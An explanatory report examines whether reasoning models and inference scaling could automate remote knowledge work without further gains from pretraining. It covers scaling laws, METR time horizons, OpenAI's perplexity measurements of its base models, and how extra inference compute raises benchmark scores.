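# Can AI reasoning automate remote knowledge work if pretraining stops improving?

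## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Since September 2024, AI companies have released reasoning models, a newer kind of language model that works through a problem at length before answering. Their success led some researchers to argue that AI could keep improving even if the older method, training ever larger models on ever more text, stopped producing gains. Taken far enough, the argument implies that AI would do the office work people now do at a computer. The argument is about what would happen if the gains from the older method stopped, and by late 2026 there was direct evidence that they had not.

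### How developers make and run a language model

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training. The model repeatedly predicts the next token, a unit of text that is often part of a word, in a very large body of text. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token slightly more likely. The leading models of early 2025 seem to have been pretrained on about 15 trillion tokens, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025). The result is a base model, which has a great deal of knowledge but has not been trained to follow instructions. For several years, developers could plan pretraining with some confidence because prediction error fell at a steady, predictable rate as they added data and compute (the amount of computer processing). Researchers call these regularities scaling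 laws.

Developers then train the model further, and the most important method for this question is reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts tasks, a procedure scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. To make a reasoning model, developers apply RL to the chain of thought, the text that the model writes before its final answer. The scoring can be simple. In an early 2025 article for Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, Matthew Barnett points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded its R1 model only for correct final answers and ignored the steps in between. Long and useful chains of thought emerged anyway. RL works best on verifiable tasks, which have results that a developer can check easily and reliably. A proof assistant can check a mathematical proof automatically, but judging whether a video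 has been edited well takes a skilled person's time.

Inference means running a model after training, and inference compute, also called test-time compute, is the computation this takes. Every token the model produces takes some, including tokens in a chain of thought that the user may never see. Inference scaling means using more inference compute on a task to get a better result, for instance by having the model write a longer chain of thought or produce several answers and pick the best.

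In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, compared pretraining to sending an employee through high school, university and perhaps graduate school. He compared inference to the time the employee then gets to spend on the job. A model without reasoning is like an employee who must write a client's report in a single draft. Inference scaling is like giving that employee 100 or 1,000 minutes for the report instead of ten, which leaves time to criticise and rewrite it.

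The comparison also explains the difference in cost. An employer pays for the hours spent on each new report but doesn't pay for the degree again. Likewise, a developer pays to train a model once but pays to run it on every use. If training costs T, each use costs c, and customers use the model N times, the total cost is T + Nc. If the developer spends ten times as much on pretraining, T becomes 10T, and c rises somewhat too, since a larger model usually has more weights to run. If the developer instead uses ten times as much computation on each answer, T stays the same and Nc becomes 10Nc. For a product with hundreds of millions of uses, Nc can make up most of the total. Ord estimates that using inference to get the benefit of a tenfold increase in pretraining makes each use about ten times as expensive as it would be with the larger model.

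RL is mostly a training cost. The model generates many attempts during RL, which takes inference compute, but the developer pays for them only once. However, a model that has learned to reason at length also tends to write more tokens for each customer.

### How the claim arose

OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that the model's accuracy rose with both more reinforcement learning and more time spent thinking, and that the constraints on scaling this method differ substantially from those on pretraining. On release day, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that o1 thought for seconds, but that the company was aiming for versions that would think for hours, days or even weeks (quoted in the fact sheet *o1*, 2024).

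Two months later, reports emerged that pretraining was in trouble. In the Reuters report *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*, Hu and Tong (2024) cited three people with knowledge of private matters who described delays and disappointing results at major laboratories trying to outdo GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early champion of scaling, told them that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. In *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown*, Sparks (2024) relayed accounts from OpenAI insiders that GPT-4's intended successor, codenamed Orion, did not reliably perform better than GPT-4. This evidence was weak for such a broad conclusion, because most of the sources were anonymous and Sutskever had by then founded a rival company that was working on an alternative to scaling up pretraining.

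Sparks took the news as a sign that the era of explosive growth in AI might be ending. Others considered the reports alongside o1 and saw a change in how AI was progressing. Ord developed this second view in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025). In one of his scenarios, pretrained models stay at GPT-4's level or improve only slowly beyond it, while increasing inference compute rapidly unlocks new abilities. Caputo similarly described a "decoupling" of pretraining from progress, but acknowledged that researchers disagreed about whether pretraining had stalled.

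Those who accepted that something had stalled disagreed about what it was. Ord thought the scaling laws might still hold, so that models would improve with enough data and compute, but that good training text was too scarce for companies to exploit them. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* described a pause with two temporary causes, a shortage of chips and the availability of cheaper gains from reasoning. For the argument about remote work, a pretraining plateau can cover all of these cases, because it means only that further pretraining no longer adds enough capability to drive progress, whatever the reason.

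### Remote knowledge work, and three things that automating it could mean

Ord and Caputo were writing about regulation, so applying their scenarios to the automation of office work requires defining that work. In another article for Epoch AI, Barnett defines remote work as work that a person can do entirely from home with digital tools, a computer and an internet connection. Remote knowledge work is remote work that produces information, such as a financial model, software, a translation or architectural drawings.

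How much of the economy counts as remote work depends on whether one counts tasks or jobs. Barnett had an AI model label every task in O*NET, a database of American occupations sponsored by the US Department of Labor, and checked a small sample by hand. The model labeled about 34% of tasks as remote, but only about 13% of occupations had all five of their most important tasks labeled remote. An earlier study by the economists Dingel and Neiman estimated that people could do 37% of jobs entirely from home. Barnett suspects that the pandemic explains part of the gap, because Dingel and Neiman were asking what people could do from home in an emergency, when standards for an adequate substitute were looser.

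The same distinction between tasks and jobs runs through the word "automate", which people use for at least three different achievements.

An AI **completes a task** when it receives a well-specified piece of work and produces a correct result. Most AI tests measure this. It can save a worker a great deal of time, but the worker may still have to choose the tasks, check the results and combine them.

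**Completing a whole commissioned project** means taking what a freelancer would get and handing back work the client would accept. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 240 real projects, most of them bought from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. Each consists of a written brief, the input files and a professional's deliverable. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators compare the AI's deliverable with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. In the first round of tests, in October 2025, the best agent reached 2.5%.

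A project is harder than the tasks inside it, partly because errors accumulate. If a project needs ten steps, the AI gets each one right 90% of the time, and nobody corrects its mistakes, the whole project succeeds only about 35% of the time. Meeting a list of requirements also doesn't guarantee quality. When Mazeika and colleagues tried scoring projects against detailed checklists, they found that a deliverable could satisfy the items and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design.

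**Replacing a worker.** Employees do more than deliver finished projects. They remember what the client disliked last year, and they often have to find out what needs doing. Lee (2026) observes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that goals at work may change along the way, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether the job went well. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required interaction with other people, so even a perfect automation rate would not show that an AI could hold down a job. A researcher at Epoch AI gave AI a 50% chance of being able, by mid-2028, to do all the steps in one of the researcher's own tasks, moving an article from a word processor to the organisation's website and newsletter, but did not expect to be out of a job by early 2029.

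### The time horizon

The best-known measure of progress on longer tasks comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a person.

To estimate it, METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful ones take. It then gives the tasks to the model inside a scaffold, software that supplies tools and lets the model act over many turns. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six independent runs per task. Finally METR fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

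p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Higher standards give shorter horizons. If b were 1, the model would reach 80% success only on tasks a quarter as long.

Lee reports that, on this measure, GPT-4 stood at about 4 minutes, o1 at 40 minutes and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, of February 2026, at 12 hours. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, at 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows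 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a press report that the newest models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

The time horizon measures the completion of tasks and provides little direct information about projects or jobs. A horizon of 40 hours does not mean that the model works alone for 40 hours, since models usually finish much faster than people, or that a manager can hand over every shorter task. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), notes that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, and that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. METR also compares the models with a newly hired contractor who has little background on the project, rather than with an experienced colleague.

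### The argument in five premises

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Gains from pretraining have stalled.
2. RL and longer reasoning still raise the performance of models, even on a base model that no longer improves.
3. Those gains extend to the tasks that make up remote work, including tasks whose results are hard to check.
4. An AI system can do the work for less than a person costs. Put another way, the cost ratio, the AI's cost for a task divided by the person's, is below one.
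5. There are enough chips to run the models on the scale of the remote workforce.

If all five hold, reasoning models could automate remote knowledge work without further help from pretraining.

That pretraining stops improving is only an assumption of the argument. If it is false, developers have one more source of progress, and automation becomes easier to reach. The premises about performance and its extension to remote work concern capability. Barnett, for example, accepts that reasoning models will excel at mathematics and programming but doubts that the gains will soon reach most paid work. The last two premises concern cost, first for a single job and then for the whole economy. Ord gives the example of a system that does human-level work. If it cost 10 cents an hour, companies would try to shift all kinds of jobs onto it, but at $10,000 an hour it might change very little at first.

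The premises are also in tension, because a model that reasons better by thinking longer costs every customer more and needs more chips for every job. Improving a model through RL is mainly a one-time cost to the developer. Forethought calculates that if each task takes 100 times the inference compute, the same chips can serve only 1% as many tasks at once. The number of chips available would also depend on why pretraining plateaued. If good training text ran out, the chips meant for larger pretraining runs would be free for RL and inference. But if companies stopped enlarging those runs because they lacked chips, the same shortage would limit how much remote work their models could take on.

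## Have the gains from pretraining stopped?

OpenAI's base models seem to have improved little between early 2023 and late 2025, and then a great deal in 2026. OpenAI released the measurements that suggest this only in November 2026. Before then, people arguing about a plateau had to rely on indirect signs, such as a disappointing product launch or an outsider's estimate of how much computation a model had taken to train. They also often meant different things by "plateau".

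### Three meanings of "plateau"

The most literal meaning is that the scaling laws have failed. Researchers measure how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen, and call the result its loss. A common way to write a scaling law is

L = E + A / C^a

where L is the loss, C is the compute spent on pretraining, A and a are constants that researchers fit to experiments, and E is a floor that comes from the text itself. No model can always guess which name a programmer will give a variable, so E is above zero. If a were 0.05, every tenfold increase in compute would remove about 11% of the remaining gap between the loss and the floor. The percentage stays the same, but each step removes a smaller amount than the last and costs ten times as much. Small and expensive improvements are therefore what the law predicts. It fails only if the loss stops following the curve.

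Companies can also slow or stop scaling up pretraining while the scaling law still holds. They may lack chips or training text, or have found a better use for the money.

Or the loss may keep falling without producing abilities that anyone will pay for. A model that predicts forum comments slightly better may not draft contracts any better, and if it is also larger, it costs more per use.

Ord drew much the same distinction when critics objected to his statement that the scaling-up of pretraining had stalled. He did not dispute the scaling laws, but thought that pretraining compute for leading models was growing less than threefold a year, down from more than tenfold. He also thought each tenfold increase had become less useful in practice, possibly because companies had already trained on all the books and had only material such as Reddit comments left to add. He estimated that the boost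 from scaling up pretraining had roughly halved since the days before GPT-4, and left open whether the slump was permanent. This is a much weaker claim than that pretraining is finished. It also covers only gains from adding more chips. Ord counted getting a better model out of the same amount of computation as a different kind of progress.

For the argument about remote work, it doesn't matter whether a better base model came from more chips or cleverer training, because either way it is evidence against a plateau.

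### The case for a stall in 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. By Ord's account, it took about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, and OpenAI was disappointed with it and soon withdrew it. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered the model worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from its competitor Anthropic. Earlier GPT models had each been roughly 100 times larger than the one before, but Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, released in summer 2025, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on a larger scale than any competitor, but reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller models.

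All this is good evidence that OpenAI had stopped enlarging its main product, but weaker evidence about what a larger model would have achieved. Scaling laws work in multiples, so a tenfold increase is only half of a hundredfold step, and people who expected GPT-4.5 to match the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 were expecting too much. Grok 4 is also hard to interpret, because xAI may have tried to brute-force a result while its competitors were spending heavily on better training methods, as Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested to Transformer.

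A shortage of chips could explain much of the pause. To continue the old pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 arithmetic operations for pretraining. You estimated that this would take at least 200,000 chips and probably more, at a time when OpenAI had about 500,000. The run would have occupied around half of them for three months, while the company also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments. The pattern was becoming impossible to sustain, because a model 100 times larger every two years requires ten times as much computing capacity every year, and even one every three years requires nearly five times as much. You did not expect another run of 10^27 operations until 2027.

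Larger models are also expensive to offer to the public. Ord's critics defended pretraining by arguing that companies could have built larger models but could not yet serve them economically. Ord replied that this partly explained the stall but did not refute it. He has a point, since a base model that is too expensive to run can't automate office work. But the obstacle may be temporary, because a large model has to be spread over many chips that exchange data very quickly, and the hardware for this keeps improving. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, Nesov expects a new generation of Nvidia systems to let companies such as OpenAI serve flagship models of the next size to all their users, but not before 2028 or 2029. He thinks Google's own chips gave Google and Anthropic that ability about two years earlier.

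The supply of text is the constraint most likely to last, because people write new text slowly, and buying more chips or building more data centres would not change that. In one outside forecast from this period, a shortage of data would not matter until after 2026, and companies would soften it by training on the same text several times and by finding ways for models to learn more from each pass.

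### Larger base models in late 2025 and 2026

The first signs of a recovery came from other companies in late 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. One outside analyst considered them the first models since GPT-4 that credibly used more pretraining to gain ability, whereas earlier releases had used advances in pretraining to cut costs. He guessed that each took 8 to 15 times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. If so, they were about as large a step in pretraining compute as GPT-4.5, but they also had another year of progress in RL, which would help explain why they were better received.

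Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, may have been a larger step. Anthropic combines many tests into a single capability score, and its models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months of progress at the earlier rate. Leaked material described it as part of a new tier of models, larger than the company's Opus line. One outside guess is that it has 10 trillion weights and Opus has 2 trillion, but neither figure comes from Anthropic, which credited the jump to its researchers and gave no details. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, scored only about 1 point above the old trend. Size might explain the difference, but two models are too few to show that, and they may have differed in other ways.

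OpenAI's training runs grew as well. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 flagship, on 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Leaked figures suggest that it trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips of a much older type. However, the Astra figure covers all training, not just pretraining, and RL may account for a large part of it.

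### OpenAI's measurements of its own base models

Until November 2026, outsiders inferred the quality of base models from the size of training runs and the performance of finished products, which also reflects RL. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, plots a direct measure of base models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and a later internal model. Pachocki published it to support a proposal that companies agree on limits for this measure.

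The measure is log-perplexity, another name for the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, calculates it on a text that the model did not train on. At each position, the model gives some probability to the token that actually comes next. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities.

Suppose a line of code has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average, the log-perplexity, is 0.77. Perplexity is e raised to that number, about 2.15, which means that on average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would have a log-perplexity of 0, so lower is better.

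Pachocki gives approximate values for several models. The two right-hand columns of the table are calculated from his figures, and the probability is a geometric average over all tokens.

| | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model behind OpenAI's 2026 results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
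| Range in which Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

These small differences multiply over a longer text. A model at 0.76 gives a typical 100-token passage about 3 million times the probability that a model at 0.91 does.

The test used OpenAI's own code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the code as a fixed snapshot that the company kept out of the training data. Pachocki writes that he chose this measure because OpenAI relies on it most when judging its progress in pretraining.

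The improvement was uneven. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reads the graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3 in early 2026, and the drop from there to GPT-6.2 was very large. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to AI systems taking over parts of the research.

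The graph therefore partly supports the people who saw a stall in 2025. As they suspected, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from RL and reasoning. The exception was GPT-4.5, which, according to thezvi, scored about as well as GPT-5.5, a model from 2026. If that is right, the scaling law had not failed, and the larger training run did produce a better predictor of text. GPT-4.5 would then have disappointed because the improvement was not worth its price to customers.

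It is harder to say whether the law has held since then. Raschka would like to see the same graph with training compute instead of date on the horizontal axis. Without it, nobody outside OpenAI can separate the effect of more compute from that of better methods. Base models are improving quickly, but Ord could still be right that each tenfold increase in compute had become less useful.

### How far to trust the graph

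OpenAI measured its own models on data that no outsider can inspect, and it has a commercial interest in appearing to make rapid progress. But the graph also shows that its base models hardly improved for nearly three years, and a company would not invent that to impress investors.

A more technical worry is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024, and thezvi notes that the graph may not correct for this. Log-perplexity is an average per token, so longer tokens can raise it even when the model predicts the text equally well. Suppose a model's negative logarithms add up to 90 over a passage of 100 tokens, for a score of 0.90. If a new tokenizer divides the same passage into 90 tokens and the total stays at 90, the score rises to 1.00. If GPT-4o's tokens are longer and the graph doesn't correct for them, it understates the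 improvement during the flat period after GPT-4. This would not explain the steep fall in 2026, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

Testing on code could also distort the 2026 figures. Raschka lists the share of code in the training data among the things pretraining teams adjust. If OpenAI raised that share, its models would predict code better but might not improve as much at anything else. OpenAI also acknowledges that its held-out sample is small. According to thezvi, Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Thezvi doubts this but does not rule it out.

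The only result from outside OpenAI comes from Microsoft, which tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same data and with the same tokenizer, with OpenAI's permission. It reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the base model for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. So a second company has built a base model well ahead of GPT-4 on this measure. But we can't tell from one result how quickly Microsoft's models had been improving, and Google and Anthropic have published nothing comparable.

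These doubts are more about how large the improvement was and when it happened than about whether it happened. The fall from about 0.91 to 0.76 is roughly twice the fall of 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and it fits with the gains that other companies made from late 2025 onwards.

### What better prediction says about useful work

A lower log-perplexity does not guarantee that a model can do more of an office worker's job. The score is an average over every token, so a routine bracket in a piece of code counts as much as the one number the whole program depends on. It was also measured on code, so it does not directly show how well a model edits a video or prepares accounts.

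Perplexity also doesn't measure the gains from reasoning, which matter most to this argument. Pachocki points out that chain-of-thought reasoning drastically increases what a model can do but does not lower its perplexity. OpenAI's models fit this pattern, since the time horizon rose tenfold between GPT-4 and o1 while the perplexity graph was nearly flat.

Pachocki nevertheless believes that lower perplexity is the main source of surprising new abilities. His best example is mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and it began getting groundbreaking results once it moved to a base model that scored about 0.76. He expects more such jumps, and thinks AI systems could produce a similar burst of advances in pretraining as early as 2027. But thezvi questions how much the base model contributed to the mathematics results, because everything else about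 OpenAI's systems was improving at the same time. Pachocki also concedes that no one could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score, and this limits what anyone can predict from the next fall in perplexity.

The graph will also become harder to interpret as models approach the floor, whose height nobody knows. Scores will fall more slowly even if models keep becoming more capable, because each small gain will, according to Pachocki, correspond to a larger leap in ability. The flattening curve would look the same as if progress had stopped. Companies could also flatten the curve artificially if they agreed to limits on perplexity. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes an extreme example, a capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model gives every token containing a Z a probability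 of zero, so its perplexity is infinite.

Early evidence is mixed on whether customers can afford the better base models. Tom's Hardware reported that GPT-6 Astra cost 50% more than GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tests. Later in the year, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20% below those of GPT-6 Astra. The price cut suggests that better pretraining has not become unaffordable, although OpenAI could be setting prices below its costs.

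### What this means for the argument

The argument's first premise, that gains from pretraining have stalled, was reasonably accurate for OpenAI until late 2025 but is now false, judging by the public evidence. It could become true again if training text runs short or if governments or companies limit pretraining, so it is still an open question what reasoning could achieve without better base models. We cannot answer it from the achievements of the latest reasoning models, because their base models also improved.

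Outside the companies, *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs* found signs of this by giving models a multiple-choice quiz about events on particular days. A model's answers get worse for events after its pretraining data ends, so the point where they get worse gives a rough date for the base model. The results suggested that GPT-5.6 had a newer base model than GPT-5.5, finished around February 2026, and that Anthropic's models from Opus 4.7 onwards all came from one training run with data up to about December 2025. The analysis is speculative, as its author stresses, but it fits OpenAI's graph. When a 2026 model does better than its predecessor on a test of office work, some of the gain may come from RL and some from a better base model, and the score does not separate them.

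The period from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 is the nearest thing to a real test. It suggests that RL and longer reasoning can sustain progress for at least a year or two while base models improve very little. In October 2025, towards the end of the period, the best agent from any company reached an automation rate of 2.5%. The test is not clean, because base models with similar scores can differ greatly in cost, and cheaper ones would have made long chains of thought and large amounts of RL more affordable.

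The timing of a plateau also matters. Pachocki says that GPT-4 was already good at using a chain of thought, and that this led OpenAI to develop reasoning models. A plateau that began at the end of 2026 would leave developers with much better base models than one in 2024, when the base models were about as good as GPT-4. Larsen and colleagues are unsure how much further RL and other later training can go without new gains from pretraining, but think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough to build a superhuman AI researcher on.

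## How does thinking longer improve results, and by how much?

Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI's base models hardly improved, but companies learned to use far more computation for each answer. They can do this in several ways, each of which helps only under certain conditions.

### Ways to spend more compute on a task

The simplest way for a model to think longer is to write a longer chain of thought. A model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, however difficult. But it can write down an intermediate result and use it in the next step, and in a long enough chain it can notice a contradiction, go back and try something else. Longer chains help only if training has taught the model to use them. Older chat models tended to hallucinate or get stuck in loops when they wrote at great length. Reasoning models can also write too much. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency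 at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi et al., 2026) cites several studies in which longer chains of thought did not steadily improve accuracy on mathematics and logic problems, and sometimes reduced it.

A developer can also run the model many times on the same problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is

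1 − (1 − q)^K

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 20 attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success, and 100 attempts give more than 99%. Something then has to pick out the successful attempt. If a program can check the answers, accuracy keeps rising up to a very large number of attempts. According to figures quoted in METR (2026), AlphaCode, an early AI system for solving programming problems, had an accuracy close to 0% on the first try, over 15% with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million.

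Without a checker, the usual substitute is a vote, in which the most common answer wins. OpenAI reported some of o1's scores this way, with 64 attempts per problem. Voting works if the correct answer is also the most common one. If a model is right 40% of the time and its errors are scattered over many different answers, a vote over enough attempts will almost always be right. But if it gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time and the correct one 30%, extra attempts only make the wrong answer more certain to win. A 2024 paper by Brown and colleagues found that the share of problems with at least one correct attempt kept rising as the number of attempts grew ten-thousandfold, but voting and using a second model to score the attempts both stopped helping after several hundred. Voting also requires answers that can match exactly, so it can't choose among a hundred drafts of a marketing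 plan.

The formula assumes every attempt starts from scratch, so it can mispredict what a larger budget will achieve. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) points out that an unfinished proof may already contain a workable strategy and need only more reasoning to complete it.

Agents spend compute using tools over many turns. A programming agent writes some code, runs it, reads the error message and tries again, perhaps hundreds of times. Each turn brings in new information from outside the model, which a longer chain of thought cannot do. The agent needs reliable feedback and a way to keep track of work that no longer fits in its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

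*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such agents gain from larger token budgets. Most of the researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). They gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt, 10 to 1,000 times the usual allowance. When an attempt filled 130,000 tokens of context, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. The model could submit up to 999 answers. In half the runs the researchers told it whether each answer was correct, and in the other half only that the answer had been saved.

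Repeated submission raised scores on all five of the main benchmarks. Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, and SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software engineering problems. Splitting a budget over separate attempts worked best on questions the model answered without tools. It worked worst on tasks in a computer environment that kept the model's files from turn to turn, which makes sense because starting again discards the work already done. The runs with feedback had more favorable conditions than office work, where no client will grade 999 drafts.

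Several agents can also divide one task. Ten agents searching ten archives finish sooner than one, and each has to keep only its own part in its context window. The total computation doesn't fall, and one of the agents or a person has to divide the work and combine the results. The method therefore suits tasks whose parts don't depend much on each other. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) counts both the number of agents and the length of the chain of thought among the things a model can learn to use through training.

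### The typical curve

With most of these methods, the score rises in a roughly straight line when researchers plot it against the logarithm of compute, and then flattens. The rising part follows

score = a + b × log₁₀(C)

where C is the compute spent on each task, a is the score at one unit of compute and b is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase.

The line could be straight because tasks differ in how much work they need. Imagine a test of 100 tasks. Thirty of them need between 1 and 10 units of compute, another 30 need between 10 and 100, and another 30 need between 100 and 1,000. Each tenfold increase in the budget then lets the model solve 30 more tasks. The model can't solve the last ten at any budget, so the line flattens at 90%.

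OpenAI published an early example of such a curve with o1 in September 2024. Its chart plots accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, against inference compute on a logarithmic axis. OpenAI left the numbers off that axis, but the spacing suggests that compute increased about a hundredfold. Over that range, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 80%, or about 9 percentage points for each of the 6.6 doublings. If the range starts at one unit of compute, the first doubling adds one unit and the last adds 50. The line had to flatten before compute rose another tenfold, because a further 30 points would have taken accuracy to 110%.

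Agents show a similar pattern on much longer tasks. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on two sets of software tasks by about 25%. No model completed AISI's simulated cyberattack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. For the best models, raising the budget 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, lengthened the 80% time horizon on cybersecurity tasks about sevenfold, from roughly 2 hours to 14.

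On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent.

A flat curve can be hard to interpret. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), which studies a test of agents that work at a computer's command line, explains that a curve further to the left means the agent is more efficient, needing less time or fewer tokens for the same score, while a curve that ends higher means the agent can solve more of the tasks. In a comparison of two scaffolds, a longer time limit closed most of the gap, so the weaker scaffold had mainly been slow. McFadyen and colleagues add that a curve may flatten because the testers limited the number of turns, even though the model could have gone further.

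AISI also found, across 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, that agents need more tokens for tasks that take people longer, which fits the explanation of the straight line. Its rough estimates are thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. These figures are best taken loosely, since a working week is only about 40 times as long as an hour but the estimate rises roughly a thousandfold.

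Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for the growing use of inference compute. A model may use more compute on a given task to do it better, or it may take on larger tasks. Only the first makes AI more expensive compared with the person it might replace. If a model uses 100 times as many tokens on a job that would take a person 100 times as long, the ratio of its cost to the person's stays the same.

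A larger budget often doesn't make up for a weaker model. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a test of designing the physical layout of electronic circuits, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 with 11.2 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, scored 0.48 with 34.5 million. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on one set of cybersecurity tasks rose with spending, but that on another the best model was also one of the cheaper ones to run. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra compute than older ones do. Better base models and more RL may both have helped make the extra tokens useful.

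### Did the first gains come from training or from longer answers?

RL changes a reasoning model's weights, and the model also writes much longer answers than its predecessor. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* tries to separate the effects of these two changes, using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the reasoning model. It assumes that Anthropic built this model from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

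Ord plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores at several reasoning lengths against the logarithm of the number of tokens, and drew a line through them. He then extended the line back to the length of the older model's answers. Any difference between the line and the older model's score at that length can't come from extra tokens, so he attributed it to RL. He attributed the rest of the improvement, along the line, to longer answers.

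| | Gain from RL at a fixed answer length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (postgraduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The longer answers used up to 30 times as many tokens on MATH and more than 10 times as many on GPQA Diamond. On the Mock AIME, where scores came close to 0% and 100%, Ord concedes that an S-shaped curve would fit better than a straight line. With that curve, longer answers would account for less of the improvement, but still by far the larger share.

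RL taught the model to make use of 30 times as many tokens, and without it most of the gain in the second column would probably disappear. Ord's division therefore doesn't show RL's full contribution. It is closer to a split between a one-time training cost and a cost that recurs with every use.

Epoch AI reached a more even division with a different method. It estimated how many times more pretraining compute an ordinary model would have needed to match a reasoning model, a ratio it called the compute-equivalent gain. To do this, it fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of a family of ordinary models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, against their training compute. It then read off the training compute at which the curve reached the reasoning model's score, and divided that by the training compute of the reasoning model's ordinary counterpart.

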